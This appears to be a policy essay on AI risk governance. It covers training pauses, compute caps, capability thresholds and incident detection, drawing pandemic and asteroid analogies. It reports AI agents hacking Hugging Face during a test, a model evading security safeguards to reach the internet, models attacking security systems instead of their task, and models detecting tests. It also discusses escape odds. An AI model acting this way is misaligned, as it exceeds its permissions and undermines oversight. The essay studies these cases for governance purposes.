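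*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to get. As costs fall, more actors find it worth getting, and the authorities have to watch or block more of them. Controls can therefore weaken even if the rules stay the same, and they fail outright if enforcement comes to cost more than governments can sustain.

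Such controls delay attackers for only a limited time. If a control on chips or cloud computing makes a capability ten times as expensive for attackers, and the price falls 13-fold a year, the control delays them by ln 10 / ln 13 years, or about 11 months. Making the capability 100 times as expensive only doubles the delay, to 22 months. If the price fell 5-fold a year, the delays would be 17 and 34 months.

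Sytsma recommends using that time to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI model is widely available. Toner's examples for biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals. The equipment and antivirals would also help against a natural pandemic, so they would be worth having even if the AI threat were smaller than expected.

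Defenders can also lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. Toner wants better forecasts of specific dangerous skills, including trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. By 2025, OpenAI's tests suggested its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with making such weapons. Toner took this as evidence that the buffer for that skill had already begun.

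Buffers also have drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted release delays useful products and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims, including Anthropic's claims about Mythos. It also creates a gap between those who have the best AI and those who don't. Bernardi and colleagues add that blocking a model's knowledge of viruses could hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease.

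The cryptography case shows how a buffer can concentrate power. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so while American organizations switch encryption, the agency may be able to read the messages of people abroad who have not switched. Sharing the details more widely would reduce that advantage but make a leak more likely. These objections are a good reason to keep buffers short and limited to specific dangerous skills, but a weaker reason to have no buffer, because immediate release would give attackers the same tool before hospitals and utilities could prepare.

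Toner doubts that any of this would be enough if AI advanced very quickly. Several dangerous capabilities could appear within a few years, and the same agencies and engineers would have to prepare for all of them at once.

### Harm from the first model

An adaptation buffer protects people only from those who get the capability later. Anyone with early access can misuse it immediately, and the first model to have it may itself cause harm. In July 2026, for example, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

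Toner excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control from the argument for adaptation buffers. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. For loss of control, the time available to prepare runs from when testing first shows the capability to when the developer lets the model act on outside systems. The developer largely controls how long that is.

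## Can warning be lengthened by slowing the hazard?

People can lower the urgency ratio by reacting faster or by slowing the hazard to gain more time to intervene. The adaptation buffer is the time defenders can use before a dangerous skill spreads, and slowing the hazard could lengthen it.

For anything that grows by doubling, the time left is:

time to reach a limit = doubling time × log₂(limit / present level)

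The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose 100 people have caught a virus, and hospitals can cope until 100,000 have. Infections must grow 1,000-fold to reach that limit, which takes about 10 doublings. Hospitals reach it in about 30 days if infections double every 3 days, and in about 60 days if they double every 6. If preparing more beds takes 45 days, the slower growth cuts the urgency ratio from 1.5 to 0.75.

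| Change | Time until hospitals reach their limit |
|---|---|
| None (infections double every 3 days) | 30 days |
| Half as many infections at the start | 33 days |
| Ten times as many hospital beds | 40 days |
| Infections double every 6 days | 60 days |
| Infections double every 6 days, but only after reaching 10,000 | 40 days |

Slower growth lengthens every remaining doubling, so a slowdown gains the most time if it begins at the start. In the last row, the same slowdown begins 20 days later and gains 10 days instead of 30.

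### What closing borders bought

A travel ban reduces the number of infected people who arrive but does not change how fast the virus spreads among people already there. In a place with no infections of its own, keeping out half the infected travelers delays the outbreak by one doubling time. Keeping out 90 percent delays it by 3.3 doubling times, and 99 percent by 6.6.

*The effect of travel restrictions*, a modeling study, estimated that the closure of Wuhan on January 23, 2020 delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about 3 days and made no noticeable difference in the city itself. It also estimated that about 7,500 people outside the city already had the virus the day before the closure. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* (Tian et al.) found that the closure came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days.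 The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reported that cities that restricted travel before their first case did better than those that waited.

Countries farther away gained more time. The same review cites a model in which restrictions on travel from China delayed the virus's arrival by about 9 days in South America and 11 days in Africa.

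On February 1, 2020, when Australia had found only nine cases, it barred most foreigners arriving from mainland China. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* says the ban aimed to delay an epidemic while health authorities prepared, since it was very unlikely to keep the virus out for good. *Should international borders re-open?* estimates that 114 infected people arrived from China in the first half of 2020, compared with 2,052 if borders had stayed open. By the formula, that 18-fold reduction would delay an epidemic by about four doublings, or two to three weeks if infections double every 4 to 5 days. But infected travelers were also arriving from Europe and the United States, and in March Australia closed its borders to almost everyone.

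Delaying a pandemic with travel restrictions hardly changes how many people eventually fall ill, so the benefit depends almost entirely on how people use the extra weeks. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, described in *Lessons from past pandemics*, cutting air travel from infected regions by 99 percent would have delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Cutting land travel too would have delayed it by about three and a half weeks. Neither measure would have reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10 percent.

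### What distancing bought

Distancing slows growth. At the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues estimated for England, cases doubled every 3.6 days before the March 2020 measures and every 12 days under the voluntary ones. Infections would take 36 days to grow from 100 to 100,000 at the faster rate and about 119 days at the slower one. Under lockdown, cases fell, moving further from the limit each day.

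In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the epidemic peaked 12 days after the closure, on February 4. Tian et al. concluded that closing public transport and entertainment venues and banning gatherings had together prevented hundreds of thousands of cases. They warned that cases could rise again if the authorities relaxed the measures, because most people could still catch the virus.

Keeping 100 infections below 100,000 for the 326 days until a vaccine arrived would have required a doubling time of at least 33 days. Slowing the spread was therefore not enough. Governments had to nearly stop the growth, or stop it repeatedly, and each round was costly.

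Australia used the time well at first, keeping infections low and recording about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. But its vaccination campaign started slowly, and fewer than one in ten Australians were fully vaccinated by the end of June 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant was spreading. Sydney and Melbourne then spent months in lockdown.

Other governments wasted the early weeks. Hallett called February 2020 a lost month for the UK. The United States restricted travel from China at the start of February, but the first test kits the CDC sent to state laboratories were faulty, and the country could not test widely until March. By then the virus was spreading in several states.

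### Anthropic's six weeks

Similar arithmetic applies to AI, except that companies choose how fast the hazard grows. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures to slow the company's work. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

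Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Amodei presents Anthropic's 14-day wait as an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that a future law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

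The AI Futures Project estimated how far these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

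The six-week training delay, by contrast, postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

Delaying a training run by six weeks sets a company back only a few days because the rest of its research continues. Staff and existing models keep running experiments, and the delayed run can use any better methods they find. Suppose the next model would make research 7 percent faster. In the 42 days without it, the company does work that would have taken 39 days with it, so it loses about 3 days.

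The 14-day wait adds more delay because it applies to every new model, and because each wait sets research back further as AI does more of the work. If a new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by 7 days. The total delay is still small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days.

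The training delay can still provide the time Amodei wanted for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. That work gains the full six weeks before the model exists, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would have.

### Slowing the inputs

A larger delay requires cutting the inputs to research, mainly computing power. In the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete. Going from 20-hour to 160-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 9 months at the recent doubling time of 89 days. At half the pace, it would take 18 months. The model assumes that new ideas need ever more computing power for experiments. If AI researchers could keep improving the software without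 that increase, the delay would be shorter.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and also concluded that caps on computing power alone would probably not be enough.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's chips that it uses to make models more capable. In their example, this share starts at 64 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a sharp acceleration in AI research by about a year.

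Companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. The sorting is the weak point, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any such work as capabilities research. This would keep companies from labeling capabilities work as safety research, but it could discourage useful safety work.

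### A halt that other countries can check

Some researchers want AI development to stop, not just slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

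The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times that many operations.

Governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster could not break the rule quickly.

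Research would also need limits, because better methods reduce the computing power that a given ability requires by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 1,000 times the legal limit on computing power today would fall within the limit in 6.3 years (ln 1,000 / ln 3). Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general models, and check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and possibly more forceful interference later.

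Such surveillance is a serious drawback, and governments could abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. That is a good argument for accepting some monitoring, but it does not show that the monitoring would stay narrow for decades.

They accept that neither government is willing to sign such a treaty now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, therefore proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments later decide to. This is like designing a deflection mission before astronomers are sure an asteroid will hit.

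In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the AI Futures Project proposed that countries delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Objections and replies

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone. Even a US–China agreement would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. These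 short delays are a strong argument against a unilateral halt, but a verified treaty is designed to address that problem. The remaining risk is that inspectors miss a secret project, which would then have no competition.

This objection applies less to slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's, and that it could cut research spending to twice China's level and still extend its lead. Pauses forced by accidents have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little. The argument depends on export controls still keeping advanced chips out of China, and on American companies preventing rivals from stealing or copying their models.

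Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. If Lifland is right, no American company or law can gain enough time without other countries' cooperation.

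A pause can also lead to faster progress later. Companies would keep buying chips and perhaps discovering better methods, and could use them all at once when the pause ends. Suppose a dangerous model is 12 months away, and companies pause for 24 months and then catch up in 2 months. The model arrives after 26 months, 14 months later than it would have without the pause, but people have only 2 months, instead of 12, to study the models that come just before it.

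AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that progress speeds up after a pause only if the limits end suddenly and progress can largely catch up. Governments could lift the limits gradually, though a rival that breaks the agreement would not wait. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the pause is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They also want limits on the discovery of new training methods, so that fewer unused improvements pile up.

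If AI would speed up the development of medical treatments, delaying it also means that people will die waiting for them. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and specialized systems such as self-driving cars in use, but the limits they propose would still rule out better general models. They argue that these losses are worth accepting because extinction would be permanent. Their argument is persuasive if a halt would substantially reduce the chance of extinction, but much less so if that chance is already tiny or the halt would fail.

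Finally, people may waste the time a pause gives them. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that one taken too early stops progress when safety work is least effective. Some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, so researchers could spend a pause studying the wrong systems. Instead of a pause, felipecalerof prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. MIRI's researchers reply that waiting is also dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a model that already exists is harder to control than one nobody has trained.

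The pandemic record supports both sides. Australia's border closure helped because health authorities had work to finish, while Britain achieved little in its quiet February. An AI pause is therefore easier to justify when it has a specific task and someone outside the company checks the result. Anthropic already has independent evaluators working inside the company. In January they could check whether its security is good enough for the delayed training run, and the company could extend the delay if it is not.

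## Can AI risk be given asteroid-like early detection?

A pause in AI development is easier to time if people can detect a dangerous model in advance. Astronomers can detect most large asteroids in advance because the population is countable and changes slowly, gravity determines each path, observing them requires nobody's cooperation, and large objects are visible long before they could hit. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

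### The four conditions applied to AI

Only a few companies can train frontier models, and outsiders can often see their data centers being built. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, would create the first federal registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

But a list of dangerous models would go out of date much faster than a list of asteroids. Each year, smaller companies can afford to build a model with any given capability. A model can also become more capable after release, so Google tries to test its models with the extra tools and computing power that users are likely to add.

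No known law predicts a model's particular skills from the computing power used to train it. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, tried to work around this with a "scaling buffer", under which tests should give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while skills improved fairly smoothly with scale.

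Even a reliable buffer would not last long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which more computing power and better methods together multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year. At that rate, models would use up a sixfold buffer in about 10 months (12 × ln 6 / ln 9), or about 5 months if progress were twice as fast.

The tools for detecting AI risk are also weaker than telescopes. Anyone can photograph a data center, but people need access to a model to find out what it can do, and the developer usually decides who gets access and which results to publish. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

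Developers can examine a model before releasing it to the public, but harm can begin during that period. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. Hugging Face had no warning. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer article by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realize for several days that its own agents were responsible.

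### Thresholds, tests and margins

The closest AI equivalent of a telescope is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set capability thresholds and check test results against them.

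Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels, and planned to run them often enough to get warning before the model reached it.

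Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to catch any model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, work out how close it is to the critical level and choose a response. The response is usually to protect the model's files better and add safeguards against misuse.

The safety margin is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. Suppose a company scores a dangerous skill from 0 to 100 and sets the critical level at 80. Scores rise by 4 points a month, the company tests every 3 months, and new safeguards take 4 months to build. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert threshold just after a test. The company finds out at the next test, 3 months later, and the safeguards are ready 4 months after that. The margin therefore has to cover 7 months of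 progress, or 28 points, which puts the alert threshold at 52.

If progress speeds up to 8 points a month and the company leaves the threshold at 52, a model becomes dangerous 3.5 months after crossing it. In the worst case, the company finds out with half a month left to do four months' work, an urgency ratio of 8. Lowering the threshold to 24 would give it the full four months, as would lowering it to 40 and testing every month.

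A wide margin causes more false alarms, because it can flag a model that scores 24, which is a long way from dangerous. Test errors require an even wider margin, since a model whose true score is 60 may score 50. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, lists more precise measurement as an important open problem, partly because it would reduce the need for large margins.

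Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also adjust a threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges the model to be far from dangerous. That can be reasonable, but it means the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether to move the threshold, whereas no single body does all three for asteroids.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The lower level can therefore serve as an early sign of the higher one. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by August, about six months later, it could not rule out that another was Critical.

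Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one.

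Anthropic also no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it does not think anyone can do so in detail yet. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months arguing that the remaining risk is justified. If a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out a lot, at least one outside reviewer has to see a nearly complete version. Not specifying the tests in advance lets the company use better ones as they appear, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed a threshold and easier for a company under commercial pressure to decide that one hasn't.

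### Twenty-seven days' notice

OpenAI's tests of its Astra model gave usable warning. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model meets this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

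OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

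OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. OpenAI released it two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first public notice. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other filters behind it.

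The notice was useful because it came before release and because OpenAI could hold the model back for as long as it chose. But the tests showed that Astra might already have reached the threshold, rather than that it was approaching it. And 27 days is far too short for a hospital or water utility to replace old software, and defenders outside the company could not extend that period.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

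Anthropic's test results were much less clear on whether AI could automate AI research. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 that day.

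Two weeks later the new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one. Models now cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress, the condition that Anthropic may already have met. Whether it has is a matter of judgment, because the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, then decide whether the difference came from AI or from extra staff and computing power.

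A doubling in the pace of progress also becomes clear only after progress has been faster for a while, so the signal may arrive after the event it is meant to warn of. Anthropic reduces this problem by also counting a doubling it expects, but its threshold then depends on a forecast. Google has a similar difficulty, because it may judge how close its models are to automating AI research partly from how much they already speed up Google's own research.

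The best response to an unclear test is probably to prepare as if the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did in part with its sabotage report. Astronomers treat a 1 percent chance of impact the same way. This works as long as the burden of preparing is much smaller than the consequences of a mistake.

### Would a smaller disaster serve as a warning?

If tests fail, people may still learn from a warning shot, a smaller disaster or near miss that shows them a larger danger in time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI advise against counting on one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. They conclude that any disaster people survive will come from a much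 weaker AI, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers cannot trace bad behavior to a cause this way, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

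Even a huge shock may lead to little change in policy. Before 2020, some experts worried about laboratory accidents and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nobody has established whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025, most such research was continuing, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

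Whether a superintelligence would arrive without warning depends on how the systems before it behave. If each attempt by an AI to escape human control has a 10 percent chance of success, people will see an average of nine failures before the first success, but at 95 percent they will usually see none. Warnings therefore come from systems that try when they are likely to fail. There would be no warning if the chance of escape rose from almost zero to near certainty within one generation of models, or if a system could judge its own chances and waited until they were good. Nobody can rule out either, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that some models do break rules while people can still stop them.

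Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people had met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug". That was less true a year later. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, tightened its security and built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 56 percent of runs that simulated the original test, while Astra never did. This is progress, but it also fits the criticism, because it shows that the behavior became rarer but not why it arose.

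Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that companies would respond to a warning shot by building more AI has held up better. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Whether OpenAI is misreading the warning depends on whether such defenses would hold against much more capable systems. One break-in by today's models cannot show whether they would, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a warning shot may not persuade anyone who does not already worry about superintelligence.

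### Would anyone act on a warning?

Others expect plenty of warnings and worry more about whether anyone will act on them. The former CISA chief gives several examples. In the summer of 2001, US intelligence had reports about flight schools and about two known Al Qaeda members in the country, but nobody connected them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals. Several analyses before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the plant's defenses. The AI incidents of July 2026 did little harm, so they are just as easy to dismiss.

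Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the governance of frontier AI has the same gap as banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when finding a risk did not mean that anyone acted on it.

The evidence from 2026 supports this view better than the claim that there will be no warnings, but governments responded more slowly than the company at fault, which acted within weeks and at some loss to itself. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The White House signed voluntary commitments with AI companies ten weeks later, on September 29. That was quick by the standards of legislation, though the agreement may not have been a response to the break-in. The pauses still depend on the companies' own decisions.

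### Closer to an outbreak than to an asteroid

AI cannot be given the decades of warning that a catalogued asteroid provides, because there is no law from which to calculate when a dangerous skill will appear. In 2026 the warnings ranged from several months to nothing:

| Danger | First sign | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach its Critical level for hacking | An earlier model reaches the High level | About 6 months |
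| Attackers get an open-weight model that can build exploits | Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| The public gets a model at the Critical level | OpenAI's announcement about Astra | 27 days |
| A model does harm during a test | None | None |

Better testing and reporting can give months of notice, at least for skills that attackers could misuse. They give much less protection against harm from the first model to have such a skill.

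Detecting AI risk is more like watching for disease outbreaks than cataloguing asteroids. New pathogens keep emerging, nobody can predict which will come next, and officials depend on reports from people who may have reasons to keep quiet. Health agencies deal with this by measuring how quickly they detect, report and respond, as in the 7-1-7 target.

AI developers can do the same. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. It expects staff to pause the work if the activity looks like a serious security violation and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a company under pressure to cut costs could be tempted to monitor less.

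### What the proposals would speed up

Several proposals would help governments as well as companies react faster. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI is speeding up its own research out of control, where some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. Its proposals for faster detection include a hotline staffed by experts, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside AI companies, as nuclear plants already have. It also proposes agreed triggers for emergency plans, which would speed up decisions, and regular drills, which would speed up implementation.

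*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, so that some of the characterization is done before anything goes wrong. Developers would then have to report incidents to a government agency, which would help change their security procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies a similar idea earlier, during training. The company thinks developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards.

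The former CISA chief wants a weekly council of AI companies and US security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models. It would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or call an emergency meeting. The council would need no new agency or law, and it would help the government characterize threats and decide on a response faster. But an incident the day after a meeting could wait almost a week, so the council is better suited to evidence that builds up slowly than to a break-in by AI agents. Another weakness is that the companies would help judge their own risks.

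An Australian proposal in The Strategist calls for a national AI crisis plan that would bring AI companies, experts and data-center operators into the government's existing emergency system. Without one, officials might use plans for ordinary cyberattacks that are unsuited to an AI crisis.

The most concrete commitments so far are American. On December 3, 2026, the White House set deadlines for the voluntary commitments of September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The teams could notice problems sooner, and the auditors could help establish how serious they are. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards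 to check against. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI companies.

| Proposal or commitment | Phase it would mainly shorten |
|---|---|
| Hotline, interviews and resident inspectors (Wasil and colleagues) | Detection |
| Registry and incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | Detection |
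| Internal safety teams and outside auditors (White House) | Detection and characterization |
| National security cases and safety cases | Characterization |
| Weekly risk council (Oman Observer) | Characterization and decision |
| Agreed triggers for emergency plans (Wasil and colleagues) | Decision |
| AI crisis plan (The Strategist) and drills | Decision and implementation |

Most of these would help people notice or understand a danger, but fewer would help them decide what to do. The FRONTIER Act has the same imbalance. Three of its four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm, including loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its files. But *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the government would see a lot and could act only on large events.

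Slow decisions limit how much faster detection can help. Suppose better monitoring cuts the time to notice an incident from five days to one hour, but a government then takes ten weeks to agree on a response. The total delay falls from 75 days to about 70. If officials had agreed in advance to halt a model's use immediately if it broke into another company's systems, the same monitoring could cut the total to a few hours.
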